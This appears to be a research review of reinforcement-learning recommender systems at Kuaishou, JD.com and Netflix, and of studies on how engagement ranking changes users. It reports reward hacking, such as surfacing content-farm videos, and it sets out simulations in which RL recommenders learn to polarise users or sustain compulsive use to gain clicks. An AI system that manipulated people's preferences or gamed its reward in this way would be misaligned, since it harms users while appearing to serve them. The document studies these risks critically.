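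A reward model can also accurately predict the wrong reward. With the same watching reward and 128 candidates, RL raised OneRec's lead in app time over the old system from 1.11% to 1.49%. But the number of videos people watched, already 12.8% below the old system's, fell to 15.1% below. Using the P-Score as the reward, which covers more kinds of response, increased both measures. OneRec also showed many more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly recut other people's material, unless engineers filtered them out. The reward model may have correctly predicted that people would watch these videos. Kuaishou cut their reward whenever their share passed a set limit, which reduced their exposure by 9.6% while watch time stayed stable.

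In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at JD.com tested whether the company's production ranker was a good enough reward model. They generated 50 candidates per user and compared where the generator and the ranker placed the item the user chose. Its average position was 15.8 in the generator's order and 15.3 in the ranker's, so the ranker added almost nothing overall. When the generator had placed the item outside its top third, the ranker moved it from position 30 to 19 on average. A random order would put such items at about 25, so some of that improvement is a selection effect, but the rest reflects useful information from the ranker.

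The team therefore used RL only where the generator performed poorly and the ranker clearly separated the right item from irrelevant ones, and supervised learning everywhere else. In a live test, this raised product page views by 0.43%. The method requires a record of what the user chose, so it can't check the ranker's scores for products the user hasn't been shown.

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix transformer that generates the whole homepage, row by row, and a reward model that predicts the value of the complete page. Training penalises the policy for departing from the pretrained model, which imitates the pages Netflix already served. The reward model is most reliable on pages of that kind. Like the pessimism described earlier, the penalty also discourages unfamiliar pages that users might have liked. GenPage raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24%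 in a live test, but that version used supervised learning on the value of each row and title. As of June 2026, Netflix had not launched the RL version.

### OneRec-V2 and real feedback

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes Kuaishou's next version, lists two drawbacks of a reward model: the risk of reward hacking, and the computing power it needed, which had limited RL to 1% of users. To address these, the new version learned from real responses to OneRec's own recommendations, which were by then plentiful in the logs.

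OneRec-V2 bases its reward on playing time, the most common signal, and corrects for video length. People usually spend more seconds on a ten-minute video than on a one-minute video, whether or not they like it more. OneRec-V2 therefore groups a user's past videos by length, in bands that widen as videos get longer. A new video's score is the share of past videos in its band that the user watched for the same time or less. Suppose someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video and 90 seconds of a ten-minute video. If they watched 90% of past videos in the shorter band for 40 seconds or less, and 30% of those in the longer band for 90 seconds or less, the scores are 0.9 and 0.3.

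Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1. Any video the user marked as disliked gets −1, and training ignores the rest.

OneRec-V2 also changed how it limits the size of updates. In GRPO, an update contains the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the probability when the system generated the video and π is the probability now. GRPO caps this ratio for good videos but not for bad ones. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 and the user then dislikes the video, the ratio is 100, and that single dislike can dominate the update. The first OneRec put a ceiling on the ratio. OneRec-V2 replaces π_old with

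- the larger of π_old and π, for a positive advantage
- the larger of π_old and 1 − π, for a negative advantage

The disliked video in the example now has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The rule, called gradient-bounded policy optimization, also makes updates shrink as a bad item's probability approaches zero, when there is little left to suppress. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it trained more stably on public datasets than the other methods tested, with competitive accuracy.

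The rule doesn't correct for which system chose the videos. Kuaishou can't recover the probabilities with which its older pipeline selected videos, so OneRec-V2 sets π_old equal to π for those videos. The ratio is then always 1 when the advantage is positive, as in the uncorrected learner that copied the old system in the ten-item simulation. This may help explain the first live results. When trained only on the older pipeline's recommendations, the system raised app time by about 0.16% in both apps, but comments fell by about 5%. When OneRec's own recommendations were included, app time rose by 0.23% in one app and 0.35% in the other, and comments rose too.

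A second live test compared the two kinds of reward directly. All three versions below used the new, more efficient network, and the figures are changes relative to the first OneRec.

| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App time, Kuaishou | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| App time, Kuaishou Lite | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
| Follows, Kuaishou | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
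| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

Real feedback led by 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points in app time, less than the 0.1% that the first report counted as significant, and was well behind on follows and comments. It takes fewer resources and avoids a reward model's prediction errors, but this test doesn't show that it produces better recommendations. Playing time is still a proxy reward.

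The version Kuaishou tested most fully used only user feedback, together with a longer viewing history. Over a week, it raised app time by 0.47% in the main app and 0.74% in Kuaishou Lite compared with the first OneRec, and LT7 by 0.07% and 0.03%. When a separate group received all its recommendations from OneRec-V2, views of newly uploaded videos without an audience fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in Kuaishou Lite, which the report calls a critical challenge. The test can't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the new network.

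### Agreement with a ranker or long-term value

Matveev and colleagues argue that systems like OneRec become consistent with their reward model, which is in effect a ranker, and do not optimise long-term reward. The OneRec reports support one of these two claims better than the other.

The P-Score predicts immediate responses to one video. The advantage compares that score with those of other videos for the same user at the same moment. It contains no later reward, discount factor or next state, so OneRec estimates only the immediate reward, written r(s, a) in the first section. OneRec-V2 replaces the prediction with observed playing time but still rewards each video separately. Its report acknowledges that the system relies on rules linking short-term and long-term returns, and names direct optimisation of long-term value as future work. Matveev and colleagues are right about both versions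 on this point.

The claim about agreement with a ranker applies only to the first version of OneRec. Even that version can recommend videos that the old pipeline would have missed, although a network trained on that pipeline's logs scores them. OneRec-V2 learns from users' actions, so it could in principle correct a ranker's mistakes.

Retention rose in both live tests even though neither system was trained to increase it, much as it did at Pinterest when engineers rewarded early signs of a return visit. GenPage's rewards for watching, finishing or abandoning a title come from a scoring system that Netflix has tuned through live experiments to match long-term satisfaction. Engineers therefore build in the long-term goal by choosing how to weight these actions, as they do in feeds that use no RL.

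### Other designs from 2026

Some teams have widened what the reward covers. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, score a whole ordered list:

list reward = Σ (chance that the user reaches the item) × (value of the item)

If 20% of users leave after each item, the third item counts for 0.8², or 64%, of its value. An item that drives people away therefore lowers the reward from everything below it, as video A did in the first section's example. This captures a long-term effect within one list, but not effects on later visits. The researchers, at the American finance company Intuit Credit Karma, report only offline results.

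Other teams have dropped the reward model. *OneBar* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Kuaishou that suggests a search query below the video someone is watching. The paper cites inherited bias and reward hacking as reasons to learn directly from user behaviour, which it sorts into six levels. Queries that the user clicked and then followed up rank highest. Queries that the older system retrieved but never showed rank lowest, below those that people saw and ignored, so some of the older system's bias remains. In the live test, clicks on queries rose by 18.7%, mostly because the system showed 16.9% more queries.

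Kuaishou's notification system also uses real feedback. In *HGenPush*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward that went beyond clicks, which mainly reflect initial interest. They report a 0.18% rise in daily active users, but that is for the whole system, which also recommends video-makers and generates codes faster, so RL's share of the gain is unknown.

One of the newest deployments is on the homepage of 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses several teacher models to correct a student model on recommendations that the student generates. In a live test from 24 September to 9 October 2026, the value of goods sold was 3.4% higher with this method than with the site's existing generative recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%), and 25% higher than with a conventional recommender. Less popular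 products also got more exposure and clicks, whereas views of new videos fell under OneRec-V2.

These tests lasted days or weeks. *KuaiRecV2* (2026), a dataset covering 124,000 Kuaishou users for 30 days, lets researchers retrain a model repeatedly as videos come and go and interests change. In its first experiments, unrestricted RL sometimes made recommendations worse in the long run.

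## Why a long-term engagement objective can reward changing the user

An RL recommender gets credit for the states its choices lead to, so it can raise its return by changing a user's interests as well as by keeping the user on the site for another video. The usual rewards, such as clicks, watch time and return visits, don't distinguish between serving the interests people already have and giving them interests that are easier to serve.

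### Russell's argument about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this concern in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), he argues that the better way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what each person likes and show them that. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

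Suppose someone clicks on half of the politics items and half of the sport items they see. Whichever topic the recommender shows, it gets a click half the time. If the person's tastes shift so that they click on 90% of politics items and 10% of sport items, their average interest in the two topics is unchanged, but a recommender that shows only politics now gets a click 90% of the time.

This rewards a system for changing the user only if the system receives credit for later clicks. A ranker trained to predict the next click isn't rewarded for giving up a click now to make the user more predictable next month. Russell's passage is about algorithms that maximise click-through, many of which optimise only the immediate click, so the argument fits full RL better than the typical feed.

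Russell also describes the process as already under way. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said in his BBC Reith Lectures that social media algorithms had more success than any dictator in history at changing what people take in. An argument about incentives can't establish that empirical claim.

### A causal diagram of the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) formalise the argument in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. The platform's system has recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the system puts them in the same state, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article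 about federal politics. Any accurate model of what happens next therefore needs a variable for the preferences that the record doesn't show.

Kasirzadeh and Evans add this variable to a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for uncertain quantities and diamonds for rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. Two kinds of path lead from a recommendation to a reward:

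- recommendation → recorded response → reward
- recommendation → hidden preferences → later response → later reward

Designers want the system to use the upper path, by finding items that people respond to. The lower path exists because what people read can change what they want to read. When a variable lies on a path from a decision to a reward, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over it, which means only that the system could gain by influencing the variable. The system has an "instrumental goal" if it can influence the variable in a particular way that would raise its expected reward.

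Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences. To define when a trained system "exploits" user tampering, they compare its policy with the one the same training process would produce if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if the two policies make different recommendations in at least one state. A system may fail to exploit a learnable opportunity because its data are too noisy or its training stops too early.

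The definition of exploitation is broad. In the example from Shani and colleagues, a shop recommends a camera because camera owners come back for accessories. If owning a camera creates an interest in photography, and the shop's policy takes account of this, the policy exploits user tampering. So does a policy that introduces someone to a composer they come to love. The definition identifies policies that gain reward by changing people, but deciding which changes are harmful requires another standard.

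Designers also can't simply borrow remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. A recommender's reward function, say one point per click, can stay as its designers wrote it while users' responses change. Several of these remedies also assume that the hidden quantity, here the user's preferences, doesn't affect what the system observes next. Clicks depend on preferences, so the assumption fails for any recommender whose state records clicks, and RL needs that record to connect its recommendations with their results.

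### When changing a user pays

The size of the incentive depends on how many clicks the system loses while changing the user and how long it has to benefit afterwards. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Right-wing articles irritate this user and strengthen their left-wing loyalty, and seeing eight of them raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%. This requires an average relative increase of about 8% per right-wing article.

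Each right-wing article costs the system 0.3 expected clicks, so eight cost 2.4. Afterwards, each left-wing article brings in 0.35 more clicks than before. The system recovers its loss after 2.4/0.35, or about seven, further recommendations. Over 30 recommendations the totals are:

| Policy | Expected clicks, first 8 | Expected clicks, next 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing articles throughout | 3.2 | 8.8 | 12.0 |
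| Eight right-wing articles, then left-wing | 0.8 | 16.5 | 17.3 |

A short-sighted system compares 40% with 10% at every step and never shows a right-wing article. Discounting can have the same effect. Even if the user stays forever, the plan gives a higher discounted return only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.91 per recommendation. With DRN's value of 0.4, the system would not follow the plan.

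The result also depends on the user staying through eight unwelcome articles. If each one has a 5% chance of making the user leave permanently, and left-wing articles have no such risk, the plan's expected total falls to 11.6 clicks, below the 12 from leaving the user's views alone.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an RL system would find such a plan. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns one point per click, with γ = 0.999. Its state contains only the number of items it has shown from each source and the number of clicks on each. There are five types of user, with these starting click rates:

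| User | Left-wing items | Centrist items | Right-wing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user receives a right-wing item, that user's click rate on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the rate can't exceed 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists don't change.

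The learner used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of state and action. With left-wing users, the learned policy had three overlapping phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing items and received the extra clicks. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and showed centrists items they already liked. The same phases appeared with user types that were not in the training data, including one that began with a 50% click rate on left-wing items and 5% on the others.

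The policy had no description of polarisation and learned from clicks alone that a run of unpopular items was worth showing, and to whom. But this strategy could work because Kasirzadeh and Evans built a polarisation rule into their simulation. They based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views often increased polarisation, and they acknowledge that it greatly simplifies what happens to real people. Their simulated users also can't leave, get bored or hear about politics anywhere else.

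The choice of algorithm also favoured this result. The experiment used tabular Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy in a problem this small. The experiment therefore shows that polarising users was the best policy under these rules, but not that a large neural network trained on noisy logs would discover it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude baseline that recommended at random for ten steps, then kept to whichever source had received the most clicks per item. Its rewards were similar to those of the learned policy. They see this as a further cause for concern, because repeated training led to the polarising policy even though a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. It also means that tampering increased the system's reward only slightly here. A small penalty for changing users might have been enough to reverse the outcome, and in a noisier setting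 the difference in reward might have been too small to learn.

Designers can also reward manipulation on purpose. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, followed up an earlier version of this work by training agents with rewards meant to polarise or depolarise simulated users. Sparr says the thesis doesn't show that this is happening now, or that current methods could do it to real people. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) describes a method for steering a user's interests towards a chosen item by showing it to people connected to that user. In both cases the designer intends the change, whereas user tampering can arise when the designer rewarded only clicks.

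### How a short-sighted system can acquire the incentive

Making a recommender short-sighted, so that it gets no credit for later clicks, may not remove its incentive to change users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this depends on the whole training process, not only on the discount factor. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender can make its users easier to predict by changing their interests, or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

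An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. With a short-sighted learner, the incentive to change users is normally present but not revealed.

To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a simple game in which an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes one point off the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, only the current reward counts, so the agent should defect. An agent trained with ordinary REINFORCE did so.

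Adding population-based training, a common method that trains several learners side by side, changed the result. At intervals, the method replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to their settings. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores at the comparison, so the method copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the outer process selected for behaviour that raised later scores.

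Q-learning with γ = 0 failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer process, settling on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were higher. The learner therefore wrongly credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and altered which users remained. These extra effects appeared only above about 60% accuracy. The simulation's rules make some shift inevitable, so the finding is that population-based training increased it.

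Platforms also have an outer process, in which engineers keep the versions of a ranker that increase retention in live tests. If a version happens to make users more habitual, the test will favour it for the same reason that population-based training favoured cooperators. The pressure is probably weaker than in the simulation, since engineers compare a few versions over weeks rather than copying learners every few steps, but a platform may repeat the process for years.

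### Two simulations of easier users and addicted users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender with an RL one. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted more "convenient" tastes, meaning tastes better satisfied by the items they expected to see. In the simulation, users in some parts of the circle also chose less randomly than others, so moving users there increased engagement, which created the incentive Russell described to make users more predictable.

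The RL policy drove users away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted policy had the same kind of effect, but much less strongly. Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users chose in three ways:

| How the chosen items are valued | Short-sighted policy | RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| By the user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By the user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
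| By the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

RL looks 31% better on the top row, the only one that resembles what a platform can measure. The RL policy gave users almost nothing of value when judged by their original tastes. Original tastes aren't always the right standard, though, because people can be glad that their interests changed. Random recommendations are also only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which an RL system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. They also used their measures to penalise unwanted shifts, a remedy that a later section describes.

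Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model compulsive use instead of changing tastes. Each simulated user combines two ways of valuing an action:

Q = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The planned value comes from thinking ahead, and the habitual value from how rewarding the action has been in the past. A user with a low β acts mostly from habit. Brief use of the platform has a 50% chance of turning into a long session, which can have unpleasant after-effects.

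Livella and colleagues simulated a bandit recommender that gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. It keeps adjusting to what has worked recently and doesn't plan ahead. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When most content was highly addictive for the users, most of them came to repeatedly choose short-term rewards over better long-term ones, which counts as addiction in the model. When most content was not addictive for them, users gradually left the platform. Few in either group settled into moderate use.

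The model suggests that a recommender can sustain compulsive use even if it optimises only for the next response, because the user's habits prolong the effect. The number of vulnerable people is an assumption of the model, not a result. Livella and colleagues note that they used synthetic data and greatly simplified users, and that their categories are not clinical diagnoses.

### Feedback loops without a plan

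A system that only responds to its users' current interests, and never gives up a click now to gain more later, can also change those interests. For example, when someone clicks on a football video, the system shows them more football. The person becomes more interested in football and clicks more often, and the next version of the system learns from those clicks.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this process with a model in which a user has an interest score μ for each item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). For a typical reinforcing item, each click raises μ by a small fixed amount and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 0.01 and the user starts with a 62% chance of clicking. Clicks are more common than showings without a click, so interest tends to rise, and after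 500 showings the chance of a click is about 98%. An item that starts at 38% tends to fall to about 2% over the same period.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They also simulated recommenders that showed five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. One always showed the items with the highest current interest, and two were bandit algorithms. All three quickly narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

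Another recommender selected the items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure, which maximises engagement in the long run, and it changed users' interests fastest. Random recommendations also changed them, though slowly, so the long-term objective sped up a change that was already happening. However, the rule for how exposure affects interests does not account for boredom, and a real viewer might well tire of a video's subject long before the five-hundredth showing.

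Users' behaviour can become more uniform even if their tastes stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulates recommenders that retrain on data shaped by their own earlier recommendations. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which rebuilt the experiment, this made users' behaviour more alike than if everyone had received the recommendations that best matched their underlying preferences. However, in one simulation in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), breaking the loop made behaviour more uniform, which suggests that feedback sometimes has the opposite effect.

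These loops make it harder to attribute a change in users to RL. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted policy and Jiang and colleagues' bandits both changed users without planning to. To show that a real RL system was tampering with users, researchers would have to compare it with a short-sighted system on similar users and find that it gave up immediate engagement to change them.

### Would real systems learn to do this?

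Even if this incentive exists, it may not affect today's recommenders, many of which have short horizons. The horizon is a few hours for YouTube's REINFORCE generator and a single response for OneRec. Ben Ayed and colleagues describe RecoMind's improvement of single sessions as a step towards long-term optimisation, which implies that the longer-term problem remains unsolved.

Influence is also likely to be far weaker than in the simulations. If each opposing article raised the click rate on favoured articles by a relative 0.1% instead of 8%, the system would have to show about 630 opposing articles to raise that rate from 40% to 75%. It would lose about 190 clicks in the process and need another 540 recommendations to recover them. It would also be hard to learn that the plan works, because detecting the effect of one article would take about 24 million showings of each kind by the sample-size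 rule used earlier. Finding something the user already likes would usually bring a larger and more certain gain.

Some apparent changes in preference may only be changes in information. Someone who discovers a new channel and watches every episode may have had the same tastes all along. Users can also limit how far recommendations shift their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations for this reason. In the model, under certain conditions, they are better off doing this even though they consume less, and in the long run the recommendations no longer directly affect their opinions. The model does not show how many people do this in practice.

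A longer horizon may even protect users. Ben Ayed and colleagues write that systems trained on immediate responses can become repetitive and narrow. Wang and colleagues, at Pinterest, cite earlier arguments that feedback loops driven by short-term signals make content more uniform and reduce return visits. Rewarding retention discourages narrowing users' interests if it makes people leave, but not if the people with narrower interests are the ones who stay.

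The numbers are less reassuring than they seem. Users in the KuaiRand dataset average about 400 videos a day, and at that rate the slow plan above would take about three days. RLUR's objective covers more than ten sessions, so some deployed systems do optimise that far ahead. A neural network can also combine evidence from similar items and users, and 24 million showings is not many for a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users.

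Changing people by showing them what they dislike reduces engagement in the short term. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the system strengthens an interest by showing more of what the user already clicks on, so it loses no engagement at the time. A recommender with a short horizon and noisy data can do that without learning a long-term strategy.

*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reviewed the evidence for each link in such a loop: what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. It found some support for every link, but the effects tended to be small or to depend on the context, and the studies' measures were too different to combine. No study had demonstrated a complete loop in a recommender with real users. The loop must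 level off at some point, because people have limited time and hear from friends, family and other media.

Stray and colleagues give two reasons why small average effects might not rule out a substantial influence on users. A recommender might influence most people only a little and a few people a lot, or its influence might build up over months of repeated themes. If 1% of users changed their click rate by 20 percentage points and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.2 points. A personalised policy could have a larger effect in such a population than the average suggests, because it could learn which users respond, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy did in its profiling phase.

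Even in live experiments, it can be hard to tell whether a recommender created an interest or uncovered one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report that a campaign of celebrity videos urging people to go to bed raised late-night use of a short-video app by 14.75%, and that the increase outlasted the campaign. They conclude that the recommender had discovered an existing taste for celebrity content, though the videos might also have created some of that taste.

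## What engagement ranking does to people on real platforms

The simulations of user tampering relied on assumptions about how recommendations change people. Experiments on live platforms can measure these changes, but nearly all compare engagement ranking as a whole with another way of ordering a feed, so they can't isolate the effect of RL. Much of the best evidence comes from Twitter, now X, whose ranking formula doesn't plan ahead.

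### Why a longer session can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, presents a model of impulsive and considered choices. It shows how a platform that wants to please its users can still make them worse off. In the model, a user who has just watched a tempting video goes straight on to the next one. After any other video, the user considers whether to leave.

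Suppose each video is worth 2 to a user, who could spend the same time on something else worth 1. After each video there is a 90% chance that the user still wants more. Once the user has had enough, further videos are worth nothing and still cost 1 each in lost time. If p is the chance that a video tempts the user to carry on without thinking, the averages are

videos watched = 10 + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = 10 − p/(1 − p)

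The term p/(1 − p) is the number of videos that the user watches after having had enough. Engineers could lengthen the sessions in two ways:

| Content | Videos per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not tempting (p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting (p = 0.9) | 19 | 1 |
| Not tempting, but users stay interested longer (94.7% instead of 90%) | 19 | 19 |

An A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between the last two rows. When p passes about 0.91, the net benefit becomes negative and the user stops visiting. A platform that raised p gradually would therefore see sessions grow to 20 videos and then lose the user without warning.

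Tempting content isn't always bad. If each video were worth 2 + p instead of 2, the user would be best off at p = 0.68, with sessions of about 12 videos. But sessions would keep getting longer until they reached about 30 videos and the net benefit fell to zero.

In the model, users know on average what a visit will be worth to them. If people underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep coming back to sessions that leave them worse off.

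### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and preference diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

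Studies of this kind usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely responses vary. A shift of 0.5 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and a shift of 0.03 SD only to about the 51st.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
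| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the service with engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. But they wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed, as with the tempting videos in the model. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets selected by engagement ranking.

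Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. The ten most wanted were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. So asking people what they want may leave them with more one-sided feeds. The team could choose only from tweets the two feeds had already supplied, which may have included few civil posts from political opponents. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

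The participants rated their reactions to single tweets on one occasion, so the study can't show whether any change in their opinions lasted. The algorithm also had some influence on the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta researchers ran longer experiments together during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of consenting users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Neither their political knowledge nor their affective polarisation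 (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) changed significantly.

A related experiment removed most reshared posts. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, people saw much less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news, but again their polarisation didn't change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Among 23,377 users, they compared normal feeds with feeds that ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. Such posts made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more.

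The change to political content was small, however. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and about 55% of those came from like-minded sources. If the experiment cut these by a third, as it did everything else from those sources, it replaced only about one post in 80. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources rather than the other side.

The study's timing also complicates the chronological-feed result. Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to University College Dublin's description of a critique of the study. For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm temporarily adjusted to show less of this news. This casts most doubt on the finding that the algorithm showed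 people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. The effect on the attitude results is less clear.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and reordered their feeds with a browser extension. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. The extension moved only posts that showed at least four of these signs.

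The experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven. One treated group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more. A day after the experiment, participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval comes close to including zero, but the opposite effects in two separate experiments make chance a less likely explanation.

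In short surveys in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more hostile posts reported about 5 points more. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

In the 2024 version of the paper, neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog reports that in the version published in *Science* in November 2025, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they responded to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. If so, a platform that ranked for time spent would have some reason to keep hostile posts near the top. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement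 ranker might therefore promote hostile posts largely because they are political.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why switching off Meta's algorithm left attitudes unchanged. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching it on separately from the effect of switching it off.

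Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on these views (0.017 SD), and the margin of error rules out a reversal as large as the original shift. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarisation, party loyalty or well-being.

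The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People who switched to it also began to follow more conservative activists, and turning the algorithm off doesn't undo those follows. By the end, even a chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown people who never switched.

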